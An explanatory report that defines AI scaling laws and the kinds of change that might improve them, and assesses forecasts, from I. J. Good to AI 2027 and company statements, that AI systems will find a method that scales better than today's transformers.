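# Forecasts that AI will discover a way past today's scaling laws, and whether they rest on evidence

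## What is a scaling law, and what would count as breaking one?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, get better as developers spend more computing power on training them. Researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to a series of small training runs and use it to predict roughly how well a much larger run will do. Under these formulas, each further step of improvement takes many times the computing power of the step before. Some forecasters expect that AI systems doing AI research will discover a method that scales much better. People use the phrase "breaking the scaling laws" for at least five different things, so it helps to specify what the method would have to do before asking whether the forecast rests on evidence.

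### The formula

The usual kind of scaling law relates a model's training compute to its loss. Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a transformer, the standard design of language model, C is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). Loss, written L, measures error. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A loss of 3.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 40, and a loss of 2.8 means about 1 in 16.

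Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of compute, on trends that span more than six orders of magnitude. Their formula had no lower limit, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Later versions add the limit:

L(C) = E + kC^(-a)

E is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however much compute a developer uses. The rest, kC^(-a), is the reducible loss. The coefficient k sets how large the reducible loss is at a given amount of compute, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Plotting the logarithm of the reducible loss against the logarithm of C gives a straight line with slope -a.

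In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to small modern transformers and got k = 86.2 and a = 0.093, with E set at 1.9. Extrapolating that fit to a run of 10^18 operations gives a loss of about 3.7, of which 1.8 is reducible. Halving the reducible part takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, or about 1,700 times as much, and lowers the total loss from 3.7 to 2.8.

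The figure of 1,700 is specific to one setup. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, and its fit implies an exponent near 0.154. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that halving the error on that fit takes roughly 90 times the compute. Kaplan's exponent was 0.050, but it was fitted without subtracting a floor, so it is not comparable with the exponents behind those two figures. Anyone who claims a better exponent has to show it on the same text, with the same tokens and the same treatment of E. Otherwise the improvement may only reflect differences in those choices.

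### Five changes that go by one name

Strictly speaking, a scaling law breaks when scaling up the same recipe no longer gives the results its curve predicts. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of that at the top of the range they tested. The forecasts are instead about a new recipe with a better curve. Such a recipe could improve any of the formula's three constants, and there are two other possible changes that this simple form of the formula leaves out.

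A method that lowers k but leaves the exponent unchanged is a constant-factor gain, meaning that it divides the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same number at every scale. If a new training technique halves the compute a student needs, it also halves what the largest developer needs. On the logarithmic plot, the line moves down and stays parallel to the old one. Even a large saving can change k only slightly. Reducing compute by a factor of m multiplies k by m^(-a), so with a = 0.093, a tenfold saving lowers k by only 19 percent.

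A larger exponent makes the line steeper, so the saving grows as compute increases. Researchers call this a scale-dependent gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares two methods that each save a factor of 2 at 10^15 operations. At 10^25 operations, the method with a constant gain still saves a factor of 2, while the scale-dependent method might save a factor of 1,000. Theorists disagree about what determines the exponent and whether a new method could change it much.

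Lowering E is harder to make sense of. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because writers are not fully predictable. On that interpretation, no training method can lower it. Different text can have a lower E, but then the losses on the two texts can't be compared. In practice, though, E is estimated by extrapolation, and the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues collect for several large text collections range from 1.68 to 2.01. Results from a new method might therefore show that an accepted estimate of E was too high. At 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues' own law leaves a reducible loss of about 0.8, so an error of 0.2 in E would be a quarter of the remaining possible improvement.

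A developer can also divide the compute better. A training budget has to cover both the size of the model and the amount of text, and Hoffmann and colleagues give each its own term:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The N term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by limited training data. Kaplan's group had advised developers to put most new compute into size, so that with ten times the compute they would train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion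 parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it across a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have replicated the equal-growth result. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal.

A better split of compute between model size and data is easy to mistake for a better exponent. With the best split, both penalties shrink at the same rate, as C to the power -αβ/(α+β), and the two-term formula reduces to E + kC^(-a), with a about 0.154. With Kaplan's split, the data penalty shrinks only as C^(-0.076) and dominates at large scale. The gain from switching therefore grows with compute, and a developer who had only ever used the old split would see the curve steepen. But the switch doesn't change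 how loss depends on model size and data, and once developers use the best split, changing it again brings no further gain. Gundlach and colleagues therefore class the switch as scale-dependent but not as a change of exponent.

The remaining change is to use compute in a new place. L(C) counts only training compute, but a model can also use compute when it answers, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many candidate answers and choosing one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much such techniques help. Asking a model to think step by step improved results on many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI systems) at least as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have, at about ten times the cost per answer. On a mathematics benchmark, having a second model pick the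 best of 100 solutions helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, at 200 times the cost per answer. These techniques don't change the loss curve L(C). The model can solve problems it used to fail because the developer can now also increase the compute used to answer, which has its own returns.

A scaling breakthrough is a new method that improves the scaling exponent or opens a new way to turn compute into capability, beyond a constant-factor gain. Long-run forecasts depend on whether a method changes how much more compute each further improvement takes, so a one-time gain such as a smaller k does not qualify. A better split between model size and data does not qualify either, since the existing law already allowed that performance. Nor does a lower floor on different text, because losses on different text are not directly comparable.

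### A worked comparison

Davidson and colleagues compared very different kinds of improvements using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method's performance. It quantifies the distinction between k and a.

Suppose someone finds a method with an exponent of 0.12, a figure invented for illustration, in place of 0.093. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 320 times the compute, instead of about 1,700 times. Suppose also that both methods have the same floor and that their curves cross at some amount of compute C0. If a developer runs the old method at x times C0, the reducible loss falls to x^(-0.093) of its value at the crossing. The new method reaches the same loss at x^(0.093/0.12) times C0, or x^0.775 times C0, so it reduces the compute needed by a factor of x^0.225.

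| Compute used by the old method | Gain with exponent 0.12 | Gain with a constant tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 × C0 | about 5 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 × C0 | about 22 | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 × C0 | about 106 | 10 |

The better exponent overtakes the tenfold saving only at around 28,000 times C0. Up to that point the constant-factor gain is more valuable, so a researcher who tested both methods at 1,000 times C0 would sensibly prefer it. At a thousandth of C0, the method with the better exponent needs almost five times as much compute as the old one. The differences look smaller when measured in loss. At a billion times C0, the old method still has 15 percent of its original reducible loss, the tenfold saving brings that to 12 percent, and the better exponent brings it to 8 percent.

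Sources measure compute gains in two ways. The table follows Gundlach and colleagues, who start from the old method's compute and calculate how much less the new method needs. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's compute and calculate how much more the old one would need. Their convention gives gains of about 7, 55 and 410 for the same pair of curves. The two conventions agree when the gain is a constant factor and differ only when it changes with scale, which is the case that matters most here.

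A related quantity, effective compute, is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A run of 10^24 operations with a method that saves a factor of ten counts as 10^25 effective operations. The multiplier rises with algorithmic progress, which means that better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a central estimate that such progress doubles effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. (Fogelson and colleagues also include cheaper hardware, so their effective compute grows faster.) The concept works well when a gain is the same factor at every scale, but if the exponent changes, the multiplier varies between runs. In the example above, it is 5 for one run and 106 for another.

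### Performance against compute, performance against the calendar

The scaling law L(C) relates loss to compute and doesn't include time. Charts of AI progress usually plot performance against time, so their trend lines also depend on how quickly developers increase compute and improve their methods. A change in either rate can bend the line even if the scaling law holds exactly.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, with an exponent of 0.093 and no improvement in methods, the reducible loss halves about every five years. If compute growth slowed to a doubling each year, perhaps because of chip shortages or investors losing interest, halving the loss would take nearly eleven years. Anyone measuring progress by year would report that it had stalled, even though every new model still fell on the old curve.

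The opposite confusion is also possible. If the invented method with exponent 0.12 were the last discovery and compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the compute-equivalent gain over the old method would keep growing by about 37 percent a year. That would look like a steady stream of discoveries, even though it came from a single discovery and more hardware.

The same distinction applies to broader measures of capability than loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for a model's capability. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. They then fitted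 these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used neither release dates nor training compute, so one can plot the resulting capabilities against either.

The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, which differs from the published index's scale. A fit that allows one change in the rate places it around April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Ho and colleagues connect the faster progress after September 2024 with reasoning models, which are trained to work at length before answering, although the fitted change comes some months before those models appeared. The fitted change also deserves some caution because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

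Against compute, they model capability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute F:

capability = s · log F + b

(They write k for the slope, but this report uses s because k already appears in the scaling law.) Their main analysis assumes that better methods raise b and leave s unchanged. The whole line then shifts upward, and a year of progress adds the same number of capability units at any compute budget. On that assumption, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. In Appendix C.1.3 they consider the alternative that new methods raise s, which makes the line steeper, so capability improves more at larger budgets.

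This is again the difference between a smaller k and a larger a, at least if the index tracks the logarithm of a model's error rate. Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to think it does. Under a power law with small errors, the logarithm of 1 over the error rate is a straight line in log C, and its slope is the scaling exponent. A constant-factor gain shifts that line, and a better exponent makes it steeper. Ho and colleagues could not test which of the two has driven the rise in measured capability, because they would have needed leading models trained at widely different amounts of compute. Even the slope for a fixed recipe is hard to measure precisely. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and a rise in the underlying exponent from 0.093 to 0.12, just under 30 percent, would be too small to detect amid that variation.

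## Who predicts such a breakthrough, and what exactly do they predict?

Most well-known forecasts are about faster AI research and don't specify what that research will find. Those with dates or probabilities mainly concern AI systems taking over the work of researchers. Forecasts of a better architecture or a new paradigm usually include no dates or probabilities. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, gives dates for specific breakthroughs by AI systems, but as part of a story about one possible future.

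### A machine that designs better machines

The oldest version comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one than people could, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

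He was wrong about the date, but his claim about what would follow remains untested because nobody has yet built a machine that meets his definition.

Good wrote decades before Kaplan's group fitted their scaling laws, and his argument doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. It requires only that each machine be a better designer than the last, which could happen through a long run of constant-factor gains. The argument also doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. If each were half the size of the one before, the total would never reach twice the first improvement. Many later forecasts keep Good's loop of machines designing better machines and add a date, but still don't specify what the machines would discover.

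### The next architecture

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has come closer to predicting a particular kind of discovery. "I bet there is another new architecture to find," he told an audience, in a remark that Gary Marcus highlighted in March 2026 in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman expected the new architecture to be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs. LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read, and they were a leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017.

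Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of OpenAI, quotes Altman as advising people to look for a "mega breakthrough [with AI's help]", but the bracketed words are Marcus's. Altman apparently said that models are now smart enough to help with such a search. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives the sentence about architecture in almost the same words and describes the audience as a room of students. So Altman was advising young researchers to search with AI as an assistant, and he didn't predict that an AI system would find the architecture by itself.

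In his headline, Marcus also claims Altman conceded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas, requires such a breakthrough. Altman does not say this in the words Marcus quotes. He probably made the quoted remark on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told students there that current sophomores would graduate into a world with AGI, but the article doesn't mention the remark about a new architecture. If he did make it at TreeHacks, he expected AGI within a few years and mentioned the new architecture as a promising thing to work on.

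In June 2026, again at Stanford, Altman defended the scaling of large language models (LLMs) against critics such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. His evidence included an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture, though he granted that the models still seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. Marcus took the earlier remark as a sign that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling. But Altman's two remarks are compatible, because the transformer's scaling curve can continue to hold even if another design has a better one.

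Altman's comparison with the LSTM doesn't make clear whether he was predicting a lower k or a larger exponent. He said "I bet" but gave no odds or date.

Dubach is more confident that a successor will come, because he thinks the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits that more data and compute can't remove. One of his examples is attention, the step that relates each token to the others, because the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A design that avoided this growth would save more compute on longer texts. But it could still have the same exponent in L(C), which concerns scaling with total training compute, not with the length of a single text.

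The most explicit prediction of better scaling comes from a much less prominent source, a forum post titled *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*. The writer argues that there likely exist "architectures which scale much faster than transformers" and that these might reach superhuman intelligence with far less compute. The argument is based on Albert Einstein, who achieved far more than other leading physicists although his brain had the same basic design and hadn't received several times as much training. The writer doubts that doubling a transformer's training compute would turn a great physics professor into an Einstein, and concludes that either ability jumps at around the level of genius or human brains gain more from extra compute than transformers do.

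Only the second explanation involves a scaling exponent, and the example can't establish it. Measuring an exponent requires testing the same design at several levels of compute, but Einstein and his colleagues differed in what the writer calls hyperparameters, the settings of the design. Another explanation, from a reply to the post, is that evolution had little reason to make people good at abstract physics, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. AI developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning, which would leave less to release. The post gives no date and does not predict who would find the faster-scaling architecture.

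### Forecasts that AI will do the research

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that there was about a 30 percent chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and about a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028. The Decoder reported his estimates in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic accepts that no one has fully achieved it.

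An AI system could fulfil Clark's forecast without discovering anything. To build a successor, it would have to prepare data, write and debug the training code, manage the run and test the result. If it did all of this with the existing recipe and more compute, the loss would fall as today's scaling laws predict. Clark's 60 percent is therefore the probability that AI systems will do this work, whether or not they find a way past those laws.

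In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also claims to have reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct that system and set the research priorities. OpenAI gives no probability of meeting the 2028 goal, and a system could meet it by producing ordinary constant-factor gains at high speed, without finding a way past today's scaling laws.

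A September 2026 paper brought together AI developers and people who warn about AI, including deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper includes tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that last months. These extrapolations concern the length of project an AI system can complete, and a system that can finish a six-month project may still find nothing that changes how loss falls with compute.

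Pachocki has also made a looser forecast of his own. At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, he promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" and called recent progress "surprisingly slow". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* suggests he may have been counting on GPT-5.5 as a base for more efficient reasoning models. If so, he was expecting models to make better use of compute when answering questions, an approach OpenAI had already begun with its earlier reasoning models.

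Altman made a more recent forecast on 1 December 2026, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, as it had in 2026, and predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would help discover new science. In the reported remarks, he didn't mention a new architecture or a change in the scaling laws. His forecast is about how quickly performance will improve, and more compute and steady improvements to existing methods could be enough to fulfil it.

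### A scenario with named breakthroughs

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is much more specific. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In March 2027, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-2 help the company make two major algorithmic advances.

The scenario calls one of these advances neuralese recurrence and memory. Today's reasoning models think at length by writing text and reading it back, which squeezes a large internal state into one token at a time. With neuralese, the model passes much more of that state directly to its later steps. The other advance is a better form of iterated distillation and amplification. The developer uses a lot of compute to get unusually good answers from a model, by letting it think for longer or running many copies. The developer then trains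 a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly, and repeats the process with the new model.

Neuralese and the training loop would both count as new ways to turn compute into capability if they worked as described. Neuralese would let a model do more with the compute it uses to answer, and the training loop would use that compute to make lasting improvements to the model. Neither implies a particular change in the exponent of L(C). Human researchers had proposed both ideas before the scenario appeared, so the fictional AI systems are making known proposals work at scale.

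Kokotajlo and colleagues attach no probability to either advance. They add that if neuralese doesn't arrive, something else may play a similar role in the scenario. That makes the scenario as a whole more plausible but harder to test, because the failure of a named breakthrough would be only weak evidence against it.

Most of the scenario's later speed comes from faster research. By September 2027, AI systems have sped up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold, so a month brings about as much progress as fifty months did before. At the 8.4-month doubling time from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fifty months would bring about six doublings of effective compute, or a 62-fold gain. Even if that gain were only a constant factor that left the exponent at 0.093, the reducible loss at a given training budget would fall by about 32 percent in a single month. Very fast progress therefore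 doesn't require a better exponent, provided that AI systems can keep finding gains at that speed.

### Companies looking for another route

Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up led by Richard Socher, wants to build the kind of loop imagined in *AI 2027*. According to GV, a venture capital firm that co-led the company's early $650 million funding, Socher's team wants a system that identifies its own limitations, writes its own benchmarks, runs experiments and rewrites its own code. The first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs" that would initially work on AI itself.

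GV presents this as a search for "orthogonal S-curves" to complement pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. "Orthogonal" suggests progress in a separate direction, so the closest of the five changes is a new place to use compute, though the fit is loose because GV names no such place. The account comes from an investor and gives no date or probability.

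Sakana AI is a Japanese company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, helped invent the transformer. When it introduced a new research group in September 2026, Sakana AI (2026) argued that it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs were left, since animals learn continuously and need far less data than current AI systems to generalise well. The company called recursive self-improvement "a natural option" for finding a breakthrough, but added that one might come "from somewhere else". It also wants to protect long-term speculative research by people.

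Sakana also has a laboratory devoted to recursive self-improvement. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms* describes a four-phase plan. The first phase is to build models that act as agents, and the second is to automate research, for which Sakana already has a system called The AI Scientist. In the third, agents write and test code for their own underlying architectures. The fourth is wide access to advanced AI. Sakana hopes to do this with moderate amounts of compute by using evolutionary methods, which generate variants of a program, keep the better ones and vary them again. The Decoder notes that nobody has yet shown that self-improving systems can offset the advantage of very large data centres.

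A better scaling exponent would help Sakana against its rivals only while they were unable to copy it. Suppose a large developer has 1,000 times as much compute as a small one. With an exponent of 0.093, the large developer's reducible loss is 53 percent of the small one's. A constant-factor gain that both adopt leaves that ratio unchanged. If both adopt the invented method with an exponent of 0.12, the ratio falls to 44 percent, so the large developer's lead grows. Sakana's stated aim therefore fits a method that works especially well at small scale, or one that stays secret, better than it fits a scaling breakthrough in general use.

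### A new paradigm found by people

Some prominent researchers expect a change of paradigm but don't give AI systems a special role in finding it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The newsletter Transformer quotes him in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Sutskever was predicting a change in how the field works, and he gives no method, date or probability in the quotation.

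LeCun, who has said "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," is more definite about what to build. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses its input into a more abstract description, discards unneeded detail, and predicts at that level instead of predicting every word or pixel. LeCun and his colleagues want to combine it with a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons to new situations. In an early demonstration, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 model moved specified objects it had not seen before. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is now working towards more general models of cause and effect.

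The simple formula can't directly compare this proposal with a language model, because such a system doesn't predict tokens. It has no next-token loss, and its k, a and E would describe a different kind of error. A comparison would have to use tasks that both systems can attempt and measure the compute-equivalent gain at several scales. The robot demonstration did not include such a comparison.

Much of this work is driven by the hope that machines could learn from less experience. Transformer illustrates this with driving. Its writer passed a test in Florida after 50 supervised hours, while the AI that drives Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, the learner drove 1,500 miles, so the gap in road experience alone is about 130,000-fold. (This ignores everything a teenager has learned about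 the physical world before the first lesson.) The gap is a good reason to think that more efficient learning is possible, but we can't tell from a single ratio at one level of skill whether the better learner has a lower coefficient or a larger exponent.

The article also acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and it describes the opposing view as a hunch. *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), from the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, claims the industry increasingly agrees that simply enlarging pre-training brings diminishing returns. Under a power law, though, returns diminish even when the scaling law holds perfectly.

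Huxiu was covering Noam Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI in June 2026 to lead architecture research. Shazeer is one of the transformer's inventors, and Google had brought him back only in 2024, in a deal worth about $2.7 billion. OpenAI was also trying to automate research when it hired him, which suggests that it sees room for improvement in architecture and doesn't intend to wait for an automated researcher to find it.

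### What the numbers apply to

The table sorts the main forecasts by what would have to happen for them to come true. "None required" means that the forecast could come true without any change to today's scaling laws.

| Forecast | What is to be found or built | By whom | By when | Probability | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines that design better machines | People, then machines | Twentieth century, for the first machine | More than half | None required |
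| Altman, early 2026 | An architecture as big a gain as the transformer | People with AI's help | No date | None given | Lower k or larger exponent |
| Forum post on supergenius | Architectures that scale much faster | Not stated | No date | "Likely" to exist | Larger exponent |
| Clark | AI that builds its successor | AI systems | 2027; end of 2028 | 30%; 60% | None required |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | OpenAI | March 2028 | None given | None required |
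| Hinton, Bengio and others | Automation of months-long research projects | Not specified | Mid-2028 | None given; tentative | None required |
| *AI 2027* | Neuralese and a better training loop | AI researchers, with people | March 2027, in the story | None given | New use of compute |
| Recursive Superintelligence | AI that improves itself | AI systems | No date | None given | Perhaps a new use of compute |
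| Sakana AI | Strong AI with moderate compute | AI systems or people | No date | None given | Not specified |
| Sutskever | New research ideas | Researchers | No date | None given | Not specified |
| LeCun | Models that predict abstract states | Researchers | No date | None given | Outside the simple formula |

None of these forecasters gives a probability that an AI system will find a method with a better exponent by a particular date. Calculating one from Clark's estimate would also require the chance of a scaling breakthrough if AI systems do build their own successors by the end of 2028, and the chance if they don't. Someone who fully accepts Clark's 60 percent could therefore reach very different estimates. If, for illustration, those two chances were 30 percent and 10 percent, the chance of a breakthrough by that date would be 22 percent. If they were 5 percent and 2 percent, it would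 be about 4 percent.

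## Has a new method ever changed how AI systems scale?

New methods have probably changed how AI systems scale twice so far. The transformer seems to have a better scaling exponent than the LSTM, the design it replaced, though the measurement comes from very small models. Reasoning models later added a new way to turn compute into capability. Of the other improvements researchers have measured, one of the most famous corrected a mistake, and most are constant-factor gains.

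### The older view

Early evidence suggested that new designs lower the curve without making it steeper. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of a data set. In each field, error fell as a power of the amount of training data. (Their exponents describe data, not compute, so they aren't comparable with the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured.)

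For language, they compared two-layer and four-layer LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which also read text one step at a time but have a quite different internal structure. All three had an exponent within about 1 percent of 0.0656. The four-layer LSTM did about 1.5 percent worse than the two-layer one, and that gap stayed about the same as the data grew. Two very different speech recognisers also shared an exponent, of about 0.299. They wrote, "We have yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent."

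Hestness and colleagues recommended comparing designs on small data sets and scaling up the best one, which works if every design improves at the same rate. But all their language models were recurrent networks. They didn't test the transformer, which had appeared only that year, so their result leaves open whether it had a better scaling exponent.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* similarly assumes, in its main model, that each year of better methods multiplies a developer's effective parameters and data by a fixed factor, whatever the scale. Extrapolating the fitted rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times in compute efficiency, though Gundlach and colleagues quote the figure for 2012 to 2023. No comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000 times.

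The same study also tried models in which the exponents changed over time. They predicted held-out results about as well as the main model did, so the historical data don't show whether progress came from a lower curve or a steeper one. The study estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2 times, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The estimate barely differs between 10^22 operations (6.6 times) and 10^25 (7.2 times), but this doesn't resolve the question either, because the fit assumed that the transformer could only reduce the loss by a constant proportion.

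### Taking the improvements apart

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They replaced one component at a time in a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

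The gains were small. The largest, 1.87 times, came from moving the normalisation step from after each block of the network to before it. This step keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. A better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, saved a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text saved 1.44, and a newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, saved 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than 5 percent difference.

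Multiplying the gains from separate papers overestimates total progress. Four of the changes separate an early transformer from a modern one, and their individual gains imply a combined saving of 3.55 times, but the measured saving was only 1.33 times. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the individual gains imply a saving of 21.7 times, but the measured saving was 7.9 times. A likely reason is that the components suit each other, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than in the model it came from.

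Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a similar spread. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes him as saying that leading companies regularly find many compute multipliers, often around 1.2 times, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He didn't say whether any of them grow with scale.

Some improvements are hard to test in tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They used a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. They used up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. The gap between 76 and 22,000 is a factor of about 290.

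### A steeper curve for the transformer

To look for gains that grow with compute, the researchers trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, an early-style transformer with the four older components, and a single-layer LSTM. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers used the same web text and tokeniser for all three and searched separately for each one's best learning rate (the size of the training steps). They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the results and fitted a power law to the best runs from 10^16 operations upwards.

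| Design | k | Scaling exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Early transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The last column follows from the exponents. The gap between the LSTM and the early transformer is more than five times the gap between the early and the modern transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as negligible. So the older view still looks right for the refinements made after 2017 and for comparisons between one recurrent network and another. It fails for the change from the LSTM to the transformer, the one change of architecture that the earlier study of data scaling had left out.

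The compute-equivalent gain grows accordingly. At the loss used in the ablations, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss it needed 29 times less, and at 2017 compute levels the estimated gain is about 77 times. The paper compares this last figure with 60 times from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* itself estimates a gain of 7.2 times for the transformer, and mentions 61 times only as another group's result for translation, compared with a translation system from 2014.

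A researcher who tested both designs only at small scale would have seen a useful severalfold gain but little sign that it would exceed 1,000-fold at larger scales. Small tests can reliably pick the best design only if the designs have equal scaling exponents.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The other gain that grew with scale came from fixing an error in the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Kaplan's group had found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, whereas Hoffmann's group put the exponent near 0.5. Later work, summarised by Gundlach and colleagues, traced the disagreement to how Kaplan's group had measured small models.

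One problem was that Kaplan's group left out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, when they counted a model's size. The table is a large share of a small model and a shrinking share as the model grows, so a count without it grows by a larger factor than the real size does.

Another problem was the warm-up, the start of training, when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's group used the same warm-up length for every run, which took up too much of the short runs. This favored smaller models at small budgets, because they could get through more text. The distortion faded as budgets grew, so the best model size again seemed to grow faster than it really did.

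Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much compute a developer would waste by using Kaplan's split instead of Chinchilla's. They assume the Chinchilla law is true and calculate the loss a developer would get with Kaplan's split. By their formula, the two splits are almost equally good at 10^19 operations. Chinchilla's split reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and by about 18 at 10^24. They caution that nobody knows which split many developers were using, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

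The correction doesn't count as a scaling breakthrough, but it is a warning about forecasts. Between 2020 and 2022, the best published guide to scaling had badly wrong exponents, and someone who looked only at the results of large models could have mistaken the correction for a discovery about architecture.

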